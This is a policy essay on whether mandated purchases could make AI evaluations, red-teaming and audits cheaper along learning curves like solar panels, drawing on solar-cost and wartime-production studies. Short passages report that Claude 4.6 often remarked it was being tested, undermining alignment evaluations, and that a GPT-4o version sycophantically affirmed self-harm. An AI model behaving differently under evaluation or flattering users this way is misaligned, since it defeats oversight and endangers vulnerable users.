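# Could Mandated Demand Create Learning Curves for AI Safety Techniques?

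## The comparison between solar power and AI safety

Mandated demand is buying required by a law, a procurement condition or a binding commitment. Governments use it, often with subsidies, to give a technology customers before it is cheap enough to attract them on its own. Solar power is the best-known case. Some governments guaranteed a price for solar electricity (a feed-in tariff), and others required utilities to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. Manufacturers built more panels to meet the demand, and panels got cheaper as production grew. According to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled*, solar went from one of the most expensive sources of electricity to the cheapest in many countries over four decades.

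A similar policy might work for AI safety. Developers, governments and independent testers look for dangers in AI models using techniques such as evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability. If procurement rules, audit mandates or subsidies guaranteed a market for these techniques, they might become cheaper, as solar panels did, until every developer routinely checked its models thoroughly.

The value of lower costs depends on what becomes cheaper. A cheaper test produces the same findings for less money, while a better test finds more. A cheaper certificate only reduces the cost of satisfying the rule, regardless of what the underlying test finds. A badly written mandate could create a thriving industry that supplies little besides cheap certificates.

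### The learning curve

Economists call the relation between a product's unit cost and the total quantity made so far a learning curve. "Experience curve" and "Wright's law" are other names for it, the latter after Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer who described the pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. The usual form is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative output (everything produced to date, not the output of one year), C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b is a constant that differs from one technology to another. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point, so every doubling brings the same percentage fall. That percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate.

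For solar panels the learning rate is about 20%. Max Roser (2023), in Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, takes that figure from an average over many studies and sets it beside the raw numbers: panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity went from 0.3 megawatts to about 579,000, or 20.9 doublings. (Those two endpoints alone imply a rate nearer 24%. A footnote to the article derives 19.3% from them, through a slip in the arithmetic.)

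If the cost of a safety technique fell as fast as the cost of solar power did, with a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output would cut the cost by 20%. A tenfold fall would take about 10.3 doublings (0.8^10.3 ≈ 0.1), or roughly 1,300 times the cumulative output. If testers had carried out 100 evaluations of some kind so far, the price of an evaluation would fall to a tenth of its current level at about the 130,000th.

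The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite a survey in which the vast majority of published rates lie between 5% and 40%. Over that range, the output that buys a tenfold fall in cost runs from the modest to the impossible:

| Learning rate | b | Doublings for a tenfold fall | Multiple of cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
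| 5% | 0.07 | 44.9 | about 33 trillion |
| 10% | 0.15 | 21.9 | about 3.8 million |
| 20% | 0.32 | 10.3 | about 1,300 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 4.5 | about 23 |

Many products have little or no learning curve. Way and colleagues note that b is mostly close to zero for minerals and fossil fuels, and Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants among the things that do not get exponentially cheaper as the world makes more of them. Even a good fit does not prove that experience lowers cost. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the curve on 51 products and found that it forecast costs reasonably well, but they point out that it can guide policy only if experience does lower cost. Causation may run partly the other way, since lower prices also raise sales.

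### Three ways that demand lowers cost

Learning-by-doing is cost reduction that comes from repeating the work. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) counts an improvement as learning-by-doing if it was incremental and came from routine manufacturing, such as a factory gradually spoiling fewer cells. The equivalent in AI testing would be a team that has run forty similar tests setting up the next one faster and with fewer mistakes.

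Economies of scale lower unit cost because a firm produces more at once or spreads a fixed cost over more units. Examples in solar manufacturing are larger factories and bulk purchases of materials. In testing, much of the fixed cost is design. Once someone has written the tasks and worked out how to score them, running them on another model takes far less effort. Way and colleagues stress that scale depends on current output, whereas learning depends on the cumulative total. This matters for a mandate because if a government stops buying, the savings from scale disappear, but at least some of the know-how remains.

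Demand can also encourage research, since a firm that expects large sales has a reason to look for a cheaper method now. Economists call the resulting invention induced innovation. Lafond and colleagues mention an argument that experience curves owe much to this effect, because rising production leads firms to expect more production, which makes research worth paying for. The incentive comes from expected sales, so a credible law could prompt research before anyone has bought a unit. A law that firms expect the next government to repeal might have no such effect.

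Kavlak and colleagues find that policies that created a market for solar panels worked through all three channels. A curve fitted to total output combines the channels, which is convenient for forecasting but unhelpful for designing policy. A steady stream of similar tests would suit learning-by-doing, while for research, a long and credible commitment probably matters more than the number of tests in any one year.

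### What a buyer of safety work receives

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or software jobs that take a skilled person hours, and score the results. The buyer receives the scores and a report on how the testers obtained them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists what such a report should document: the system version, the test environment, the tasks, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real danger.

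Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for ways a model misbehaves or its safeguards fail. The red team tries to get the model past its safety restrictions ("jailbreaking") and adapts to what works, which a fixed test cannot do. The buyer receives a list of the attacks that succeeded, ideally with enough detail for the developer to repeat them. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition that turned up more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in use. A short list is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low, because teams with little access or money often miss flaws, and that results vary with the make-up of the team, the number of rounds and the tools available.

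Interpretability methods aim to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it processes text, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. The buyer might receive software for doing this or a written finding, for instance that a model's internal activity shows it recognised it was being tested, even though its answers never mention this. This work requires access to the model's internals, which a developer may be unwilling to give.

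Instead of naming any of these techniques, a legal rule might well require a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a developer's models or practices against a stated standard. An auditor can use all three techniques or only check paperwork. Casper and Mindermann describe the field of AI auditing as "developing but still immature", so buyers can't be sure what they will get for the price of an audit.

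### From cheap solar to cheap oversight

Jacob Steinhardt, a founder of the AI evaluation group Transluce, made the comparison with solar explicit in an early 2026 essay, *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*. He advises engineers who wonder how to be useful to build things. He argues that technology repeatedly drove governance in climate policy, food safety and the response to COVID-19, either by measuring a problem or by making good behaviour cheap. Satellites, for example, traced methane leaks to particular operators. The costs of wind and solar power fell as production grew, until clean energy was the default choice and the market funded further research by itself. Similarly, he says, subsidised milk depots proved that there was a market for pasteurised milk, and commercial investment later brought the cost down.

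Steinhardt thinks that thorough evaluation of AI could become standard practice in the same way. Developers want to know whether their systems behave as intended, and customers want assurance, so once evaluation is cheap, market forces and worries about liability should drive its adoption. He says this has not happened yet, partly because good evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) is very expensive, though he reports that Transluce's own tool, Docent, is already following Wright's law. Most customers today want tests for toxic language, false statements or regulatory compliance. Demand for tests of subtler failures, such as deception over a long task, is small but growing, and he likens work on them to early investment in solar.

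The essay does not call for a purchase mandate. A mandate comes in as soon as one asks who will buy the early, expensive units, and with that addition the argument has four premises:

1. Governments or other large buyers can create demand for serious safety checks.
2. A larger volume of checks lowers the cost of each one.
3. The checks stay as good as they were while they get cheaper.
4. Once checks are cheap, developers adopt them widely, even where no rule compels them.

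Existing regulations and company commitments already create some demand for safety techniques by requiring developers to assess risks, as Casper and Mindermann observe, but creating enough demand is harder. Way and colleagues model an investor who divides money between a mature technology and an expensive new one whose cost falls quickly with experience. Under some conditions, they find a sharp threshold in total demand, below which the investor should put little money into the new technology and above which the investor should put in most of it. If safety techniques behave similarly, a small mandate could achieve almost nothing where a somewhat larger one would have transformed the market. There are few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, so low volume is a real concern if it is measured in whole audits.

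Some legal thinkers would make regulation depend on the availability of cheap compliance tools. The law and policy outlet Lawfare carried a conversation about such provisions, called "automatability triggers". They would spare start-ups, for which compliance is a heavier burden than it is for large firms. But they would also remove the early, expensive purchases on which the solar comparison depends, so somebody else would have to pay to bring costs down.

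The claim that volume lowers cost is most plausible where the work repeats, and much safety testing does not repeat for long. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers keep introducing new benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models), and that developers improve on them, game them and saturate them. A benchmark is saturated when so many models come close to the top score that their results no longer distinguish them. A testing firm must then design a new one, which in the formula puts it back near the first unit of a new product. The software for running tests and reading through the results does carry over, however, so the machinery of testing could have a learning curve even if individual tests are replaced too soon to have one.

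Quality is harder to measure in safety testing than in solar power. A watt is the same whether it comes from a cheap panel or an expensive one, and it can be checked with a meter, but safety testing has no such unit. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts on the goals its developer intends. A test can therefore lose value even if its price stays the same. They also note that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The cost per test can fall while the cost per danger found rises, and a buyer who looks only at the price of tests will not notice.

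The evidence on voluntary adoption is discouraging. Casper and Mindermann state that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their clearest example is child sexual abuse imagery and AI-made nude images of real people. The science in this area is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles they name are standardisation, adoption and how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Price may play some part, but they do not name it as a main obstacle.

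### A panel earns money, and a safety check usually costs it

Adoption of safety checks is doubtful because, unlike solar panels, they normally produce nothing the developer can sell and replace nothing more expensive. Solar panels produce electricity, which people already buy, so once solar power is cheaper than coal and gas, even a utility with no interest in the climate will choose it. Skipping a safety check, by contrast, is free. Even a check with no fee would take up staff time, might expose trade secrets, and could lead to a finding that delays a release. Casper and Mindermann point out that risk assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. The auditor's fee is small by comparison and is unlikely to be what deters a developer.

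This difference also affects how fast a technique could move along its learning curve. As solar panels got cheaper, they became worth buying for new uses, and the added output lowered the price again. Between 1976 and 2019, cumulative solar capacity doubled about every two years. If a law required 100 audits a year and nobody bought any others, cumulative output would reach 200 after two years, 400 after four and 800 after eight, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. At solar's learning rate of 20%, the cost of an audit would fall by about half after ten years, which is a useful saving, but the tenfold fall would take nearly 1,300 years. Lawmakers could keep widening the mandate, but each widening would need a political decision, whereas lower panel prices attracted new buyers without one.

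Some checks pay for themselves. Doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, according to Casper and Mindermann, so a developer that can show its agent is dependable may well sell more of them. Customers have the most demand for checks against failures that would harm them. A bank has good reason to pay for a test of whether an agent will corrupt its accounts, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. A lower price would not persuade the bank to buy the second test.

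## What made solar panels cheap

Solar power once had few willing buyers too. Nemet (2006) observed in *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions…?* that panels had become nearly a hundred times cheaper since the 1950s but still could not compete with coal or gas in most uses. Governments made up the difference, often through feed-in tariffs, which fixed the price paid for solar electricity at the time of investment, usually far above what other generators earned.

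Sales followed these policies closely. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) shows that Japanese demand was low until the government introduced a feed-in tariff after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and that it dropped in 2015 when the government cut the tariff, even though panels were still getting cheaper. German sales fell in the same way after mid-2012. Explaining how those sales lowered costs requires looking at what goes into a panel.

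### The cost of a watt

A manufacturer slices purified silicon into thin wafers, turns each wafer into a cell that generates electricity, and assembles the cells into a panel, or module. Kavlak and colleagues describe the cost of this process, in dollars per watt, with one equation:

C = α / (σ·A·η·y) × ( A·v·ρ·p + c·A + p₀·(K/K₀)^(−0.27) )

The large bracket is the cost of one cell, in three parts. The silicon costs A·v·ρ·p, where A is the area of the wafer, v the silicon used per unit of area (including what is lost as sawdust), ρ its density and p its price. Other materials, such as glass and silver paste, cost c per unit of area. The last term covers labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, which come to p₀ per cell in a reference factory of size K₀ and vary with K, the number of panels the factory makes in a year. The exponent of −0.27 means that doubling the size of the factory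 cuts these costs per cell by about 17%.

The fraction in front converts cost per cell into cost per watt. Here σ is the strength of sunlight, α is the share of the panel's surface that cells cover, η is the efficiency (the fraction of the sunlight that becomes electricity), and y is the yield (the share of output that is not faulty). Efficiency and yield are in the denominator, so improving either one lowers every cost per watt, including silicon, glass and labour.

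Kavlak and colleagues applied the equation to data from three years. In 2015 dollars, panels cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. The early data are thin. The 1980 cost is the average of two figures, about $22 and $36, and estimates of that year's silicon price ranged from $66 to $162 per kilogram.

### Dividing up the saving

The savings from each variable can't be added to get the total saving, because the variables multiply one another. Suppose a firm spends $100 on silicon for a panel, then halves both the amount it uses and the price per gram. Its bill falls to $25, a saving of $75. Either change alone would have saved $50, so adding the two would overstate the saving as $100.

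Kavlak and colleagues solve this by multiplying a representative cost for the period by the logarithm of the factor by which each variable changed the cost. The representative cost is (C₁ − C₂) / ln(C₁/C₂), which lies between the starting cost C₁ and the final cost C₂. In the silicon example it is $54.10, so each halving accounts for 54.10 × ln 2, or $37.50, and the two shares sum to the $75 reduction.

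The same steps give the contribution of larger factories after 2001. A typical factory made about 81,000 panels a year in 2001 and 3.35 million in 2012, about 41 times as many. By the equation, that growth would cut plant costs per cell to about 37% of their earlier level. Plant costs per watt fell from $2.33 to $0.38, and their representative value is about $1.08. This is multiplied by the logarithm of 0.37, which is almost exactly 1 ignoring its sign, so larger factories account for $1.08 of the $3.00 fall in those years, or 36%.

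| What changed | 1980 to 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of whole fall | Main cause assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% | Research |
| Cost of other materials | Lower per unit of area | 22% | 14% | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% | 16% | Other industries, then scale |
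| Silicon used | 2.5 mm to 0.4 mm of thickness, with waste | 15% | 8% | 14% | Research |
| Wafer area | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% | Research |
| Plant size | 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 8% | 36% | 11% | Scale |
| Yield | 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% | Learning-by-doing |
| Plant costs at a fixed size | Uncertain | −5% | 4% | −4% | Unassigned |

No single improvement dominated the fall in solar panel costs. In MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, Jessika Trancik, one of the study's three researchers, stresses the value of having many "knobs" to turn, because a technology with many ways to get cheaper is less likely to run out of them soon.

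The column for the whole period mostly reflects the years before 2001, because $25 of the $28 fall in cost happened then. But cost fell almost fourfold in the eleven years after 2001, compared with sevenfold in the twenty-one years before. The 36% for plant size after 2001 is therefore probably a better guide to what mass production can do than the 11% for the whole period.

### Research did more than practice

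The last column of the table is a matter of judgement. Kavlak and colleagues counted an improvement as research, rather than scale or learning-by-doing, if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. By that definition, public and private research produced 59% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, economies of scale 22% and learning-by-doing 7%. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon, which was due to the microchip industry. After 2001, scale contributed about as much as research. The figures in the table add up to about 47% for scale and 43% for research.

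Yield is the only item they assigned to learning-by-doing. This may be too strict, because practice on the factory floor could also have helped firms make larger wafers and waste less silicon. If learning-by-doing deserves half the credit for both, its share rises to about 20%, still well below research's share. Gains from yield are also limited, because once 95% of output is sound, perfect manufacturing would lower the cost per watt by only another 5%.

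Nemet had already found, using a different model, that learning-by-doing mattered little. In that model, larger plants accounted for 43% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2001, higher efficiency for 30% and cheaper silicon for 12%. Kavlak and colleagues put plant size at 8% for the same years. The estimates differ because Nemet assumed that every cost fell as factories grew and left out materials other than silicon, whereas Kavlak and colleagues applied the effect of plant size only to costs such as labour and equipment.

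However, the two studies agree that practice did little to make panels cheaper, and Nemet supports this with some history. Manufacturers of commercial cells made only six of the 16 record advances in the efficiency of laboratory cells after 1980. Universities and government programmes, which produced hardly any panels, made the rest. Firms also didn't need long experience to run large factories. Q-Cells, a German company, started production in 2001 with a line that could make 12 megawatts a year and was making 50 within two years. Nemet concludes that the ability to raise money and bear risk mattered more than experience. The improvements in which practice played a larger part, such as better yield and thinner wafers, account for only about a tenth of the fall in cost.

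If AI safety testing followed the same pattern, merely ordering more of today's tests would reduce costs modestly. Most of the reduction would have to come from research into better methods and from running tests on a much larger scale.

### How much of the fall belongs to policy

The best-known result in Kavlak and colleagues' paper is that policies which created a market for solar panels caused about 60% of the fall in cost. They credit these policies with all the economies of scale (22%), all the learning-by-doing (7%) and half of the contribution from research (about 30%), assuming that firms did half the research and did it because they expected sales. The half is a rough estimate based on the similar size of public and private research budgets, and it assumes that a private dollar was as productive as a public one. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely,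 the policies' share would be 29%, which they describe as roughly a third. For the years after 2001 alone, the method that gave 60% gives about 75%.

This sum shows how much of the fall came through channels that demand could affect. It doesn't show how much would have happened without subsidies, because some customers would have bought panels anyway. Nemet mentions navigation, telecommunications and remote homes as early markets. We need other methods to separate what demand caused from progress that would have happened regardless.

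Part of the fall came from outside the solar industry. Kavlak and colleagues added up the contributions of silicon prices, wafer area and equipment, and put this part at 23% at most. This figure overlaps with the 60%, because they also count larger wafers under research. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers largely used wafers that chipmakers had rejected, so they benefited from the chip industry's skill in purifying silicon and growing crystals.

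That source of cheap silicon eventually proved too small. Around 2006 the solar industry began to use more silicon than chipmakers did, and its price surged until producers built more capacity. A subsidy for buyers can therefore raise a product's price for a few years if some ingredient is scarce. A sudden audit mandate might similarly raise audit fees, because few people are qualified to do the audits.

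### Panel makers without subsidies

Gerarden addresses the missing comparison with a model of 15 firms that had about 70% of the world market for conventional panels between 2010 and 2015. Each quarter, a firm decides how many panels to sell in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world, and whether to invest in a more efficient panel. A more efficient panel needs less material per watt, which lowers the firm's costs on every later sale, so subsidies for buyers can lead manufacturers to innovate.

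Gerarden first estimated how buyers responded to prices and subsidies, then used the firms' market shares to estimate their production costs, since in this kind of competition a firm with lower costs sells more. Finally, Gerarden estimated how much an improvement must cost for firms to make one slightly less than once a year. The estimate was about $109 million, with a wide margin of error ($56 million to $202 million), and the implied yearly spending is in line with what some of the firms reported.

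Gerarden then used the model to simulate the same six years without subsidies. If production costs had still fallen as they did, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity. But without subsidies, firms would also have found less innovation worthwhile. When the model included this effect, installations were 78% lower, and panel prices fell only about a third as much as they did with subsidies.

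The 78% is much less certain than the 51%. The model covers only one kind of innovation, efficiency, which explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs in those years. To reach 78%, Gerarden assumes that subsidies encouraged every other cost reduction in the same proportion, and calls the result "somewhat speculative". Induced innovation adds only 4% to the economic benefits of the subsidies in a conservative version that counts efficiency alone, but more than doubles them under the broader assumption. The model is good evidence that subsidies created sales and that firms had a reason to respond, but it leaves the size of the response very uncertain.

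Gerarden also simulated removing only the German subsidies. These subsidies had led firms to innovate, which made panels cheaper and increased installations around the world. Excluding panels that Germans bought simply because of the subsidy, 86% of the extra installations were outside Germany. Germany thus paid for innovation that mostly helped buyers elsewhere. That was good for the climate, but it gives each government a reason to wait for another to pay, and Gerarden argues for international coordination. A country that required expensive AI audits before others did could be in the same position if the tools its auditors developed were available abroad.

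### Installation and other local costs

A solar panel is of little use without mounting hardware, an inverter to convert the current, and somebody to install it all. Kavlak and colleagues left these costs out, but they have fallen too. Nemet notes that inverters and other components improved at about the same rate as panels, and Gerarden reports that installation also became cheaper. Still, when large American solar plants met the government's 2020 cost target three years early, the Department of Energy attributed this mostly to cheaper panels and related hardware.

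Installing panels is arguably more like auditing than making them is, because workers have to do it separately for each customer. Practice also seems to reduce costs more in installation than in manufacturing. In a model of the Californian market, Bradt finds that a 1% increase in the number of systems a firm has installed lowers its installation-specific costs by 0.7%. If that relation held over a full doubling, the learning rate for those costs alone would be about 38%, nearly twice the rate for panels.

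Bradt also finds that rival installers pick up some of what a firm learns. This spreads the savings but weakens a firm's incentive to take on early, unprofitable work to gain experience. A state subsidy can make up for that weaker incentive. California's raised the entry of new installers by 9%, but it raised the number of systems installed by only 4%, far less than the effect Gerarden finds for national subsidies worldwide. Testing firms might learn from practice as installers do, but a small subsidy in one state or country may not give them much more practice.

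### Prices can mislead

Panel prices have continued to fall since these studies, though not steadily. pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025) gives a benchmark of $0.088 per watt for Chinese export panels in November 2025. Two months later the benchmark was $0.115, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026), as the market reacted to the removal of a Chinese export rebate and to more expensive cells. It was $0.109 in late July, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). A tax change and more expensive cells were enough to raise the price by about 30% between November and January, without any loss of manufacturing skill.

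Competition can have the opposite effect. Nemet suggests that manufacturers' profit margins may have shrunk from 30–50% in the early years to almost nothing by 2001, which would make a learning rate calculated from prices 3 to 5 percentage points too high. Similarly, audit fees might fall only because auditors had started to undercut one another.

The usual estimate of solar's learning rate is still about 20%, but Nemet got 26% from one survey of past prices and 17% from another. If production grew by 15% a year, panels would fall to $0.30 per watt in 2039 at the higher rate and in 2067 at the lower one. Production actually grew much faster, and by the end of 2025 Chinese panels already cost less than a third of that price.

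### Why panels suited this kind of policy

Much of solar's success depended on panels being a standard product. Firms sell them by the watt, and most come in one of two sizes, with 60 or 72 cells and standard electrical properties. Buyers can therefore compare offers on price, and a factory can make the same panel millions of times. In the early 1970s, the American space programme bought nearly all the panels, and many were custom-made. Nemet lists the later move to standard products as one likely reason why prices fell. In AI safety, a test for bioweapons knowledge and a test for deception are different products, so making a hundred different tests may not give anyone much practice at making any one of them.

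Factories and trade then let demand in one country fund improvements everywhere. A manufacturer could build a plant a thousand times larger than its predecessors because it could sell to the whole world, and Chinese firms made about two-thirds of all panels between 2010 and 2015. Trade has always faced barriers, and still does. S&P Global (2026) puts the American price at about 34 cents per watt in early 2026, roughly three times the price in Europe or for export from China. AI testing software could cross borders more easily than panels do, though access to a developer's unreleased model may not.

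Anyone with the right equipment can also check how well a panel works, using standard tests to verify the efficiency printed on its specification sheet. Feed-in tariffs gave owners a reason to choose good panels, because the tariffs paid for electricity rather than for panels, and an owner whose panels performed badly earned less. An audit mandate normally gives a developer no similar reason to choose a capable auditor, because the developer has met its obligation once the audit is done, even if the auditor was incapable of finding anything.

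Even in solar, one early fall in price came partly from a fall in quality. Satellites made up 96% of the market in 1974, but by 1979 uses on the ground made up 64%. Manufacturers cut their target for a panel's working life from 20 years to 5, which did the new customers no harm because uses such as navigation buoys did not need panels as efficient or durable as those in space. Panels for satellites cost 2.5 times as much per watt as the others, and Nemet calculates that the change in customers explains $22 of a $28 fall in the average price that the model could not otherwise account for. On a chart of dollars per watt, this fall looks like rapid technical progress. A shift from thorough AI safety tests to light ones would also lower the average price of a test, and the buyer might be unable to tell that the product had changed.

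## How much of a cost fall demand causes

Solar panels could have followed much the same learning curve if they had become cheaper for reasons unrelated to demand and customers had responded by buying more. Economists call this reverse causality. It matters to a government that wants to know how much its planned large orders will lower the price of a product.

### Nordhaus's criticism

Climate-policy models often assume that clean technologies get cheaper as the world builds more of them. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus argues, with a few lines of algebra, that a curve fitted to past prices reflects other influences on price as well as learning.

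Suppose that cost falls for two reasons. Experience lowers it in the usual way, and it also falls at a steady rate h for outside reasons, meaning anything that does not depend on how much of the product firms have made, such as a better material from another industry:

C = C₁ · x^(−b) · e^(−ht)

Here t is time in years. Taking logarithms gives

ln C = ln C₁ − b·ln x − h·t

Now let cumulative output grow at a steady rate g from a starting value x₀, so that ln x = ln x₀ + g·t. Rearranging gives t = (ln x − ln x₀)/g, and substituting this for t leaves

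ln C = constant − (b + h/g)·ln x

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output and measures the slope will get b + h/g and mistake it for b.

In an extreme case, experience has no effect on cost (b = 0), outside progress lowers cost at a rate of 10% a year (h = 0.10) and cumulative output grows at a rate of 30% a year (g = 0.30). The fitted slope is one third, which gives an apparent learning rate of 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. Cumulative output doubles every 2.3 years, and over that time outside progress alone lowers cost by about 21%, regardless of how much is produced.

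Those numbers are close to solar's. Solar's cumulative capacity doubled about every two years, so outside progress that cut costs by about 11% a year would have produced a 20% learning rate by itself. Engineering studies of what changed inside the panel make that explanation implausible, but price data alone can't rule it out.

Reverse causality affects the fitted slope through g. Suppose sales would have grown by 10% a year anyway, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%. A price falling at 10% a year then adds another 20 percentage points, so g is 0.30, as in the example. The falling price causes two-thirds of the growth in output, and none of the growth causes the price to fall. In this simple model, reverse causality creates a false curve only if there is also some outside progress, as there probably is for most technologies. If h is zero, the fitted slope is exactly b, however strongly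 sales respond to price.

With output growing at 30% a year, three quite different technologies could all show the same 21% learning rate. They would respond very differently to a policy that raised cumulative output to ten times what it would otherwise have been:

| Outside progress (h) | True b | True learning rate | Effect of the policy on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 21% | 54% lower |
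| 0.05 | 0.17 | 11% | 32% lower |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% | None |

Estimating b and h together, by adding a time trend to the analysis, usually fails. When output grows steadily, the logarithm of cumulative output is almost a straight line against time, so the data contain very little information about which of the two lowered the cost.

### Evidence from the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, economists need products whose output rose and fell for reasons other than price. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found hundreds of them in American military production during the Second World War, when orders depended on the fighting. Their 2020 working paper quotes an official review of army purchasing from 1943: "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts in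 1940, but by March 1942 only three remained, which concerned fast delivery and the best use of existing factories.

Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Monthly output reached 400 by September, levelled off, and had dropped sharply by the next spring, so it did not simply track time. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output dropped, which suggests that cumulative output mattered more than the current rate of production.

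Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The most detailed contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for particular aircraft at particular plants, with some for ships and vehicles. The broadest gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products and comes from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches.

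In each case they related the change in the logarithm of cost to the change in the logarithm of cumulative output, plus a constant. The constant estimates how fast cost would have fallen with no new experience, which is h in the formula above, and the coefficient on cumulative output estimates b. Converted into learning rates, their results are:

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
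|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs (523 products) | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

On average across the three, experience and time contributed about equally. This is some of the best evidence that buying more of a product makes it cheaper, because the buyer's reasons had so little to do with cost. Adding the time trend also changed the estimates fairly little, whereas in Nordhaus's data it changed some slopes more than tenfold.

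The learning rates are low, however. Unit costs, probably the closest of the three measures to what a buyer cares about, fell by only 4% with each doubling of cumulative output. The higher figure for labour comes mainly from aircraft, a young industry that was improving quickly. Results also varied a lot between products. Prices rose during the war in the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing, and the researchers left it out of the combined estimate. In the medical and chemical branches, the estimated effect of experience changed sign once the researchers allowed for time. They advise governments to check that a product has a history of getting cheaper with experience before trying to stimulate demand for it.

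The contract prices are the weakest of the three sources. Their 7% estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect disappears if each branch has its own time trend. All the estimates depend on guesses about how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, the researchers estimated that firms had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assumed each model started with experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. Under other plausible guesses, time usually accounts for a larger share of the cost fall, up to about 70%.

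"Time" also covers many kinds of progress. In the labour data, the time trend alone reduced hours per unit by about 23% a year, which is very fast for progress supposedly unrelated to production. Federal research spending was growing rapidly, and factories were getting new equipment. Some of this progress probably resulted from the mobilisation as a whole, even though it did not depend on making more of any one product. A large programme that buys many related products might therefore lower costs by more than the learning rate for each product implies. However, the researchers had no monthly data on research spending, so they may have attributed some savings from research to experience.

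If time also explained half of solar's 20% learning rate, the true b would be half as large, and halving b squares the increase in output needed for a given saving. Cutting cost tenfold through experience alone would then take about 1.6 million times the starting output, instead of 1,300 times. The rest of the observed fall in cost would come from outside progress, with or without a mandate.

### Why the busiest factories improved most

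*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that reverse causality had distorted earlier studies of wartime American aircraft plants. The government had sent orders to the plants it thought could deliver, and economists later credited the orders with making those plants productive. According to the 2023 version of the paper, the production lines with the highest cumulative output in May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier.

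Ilzetzki's solution was to use changes in demand that came from military strategy. Officials might choose one bomber plant over another because it was more efficient, but the needs of the war determined how many bombers they bought relative to fighters or transport planes. Demand for bombers surged after Pearl Harbor, and demand for fighters rose again in 1943 when it became clear that bombers needed escorts. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each line's orders from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants, and used only the predicted orders to measure the effect of demand. The data cover 61 plants and 204 plant-model combinations.

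An extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1% within a year. If that relation held for a full doubling of orders, each plane would need about a fifth less labour. Plants that began the war already using their buildings and equipment intensively gained about 60% more in output per hour than plants that began it with slack, and about twice as much once Ilzetzki also accounted for floor space. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant with no idle machines to switch on has to find a better way of working to meet a new order.

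Better production methods were often already well known. Before the war, workers built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specification, although car makers had used assembly lines for decades. Line production was too expensive at peacetime volumes, and orders were too erratic. Large orders made the investment worthwhile. The armed forces helped by agreeing to buy standard models, which separate centres then modified for particular uses. Busy plants also sent more work to subcontractors, about 10% of their production hours in the six months after a rise in demand. They also tried harder to keep workers from leaving or missing shifts.

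All this happened even though most contracts reimbursed manufacturers' costs and added a fixed fee, which gave them little direct reason to economise. The hope of further orders and the pressure to deliver seem to have been enough incentive. A rush of mandatory AI audits might likewise push testing firms to automate manual work, or to do each audit less carefully.

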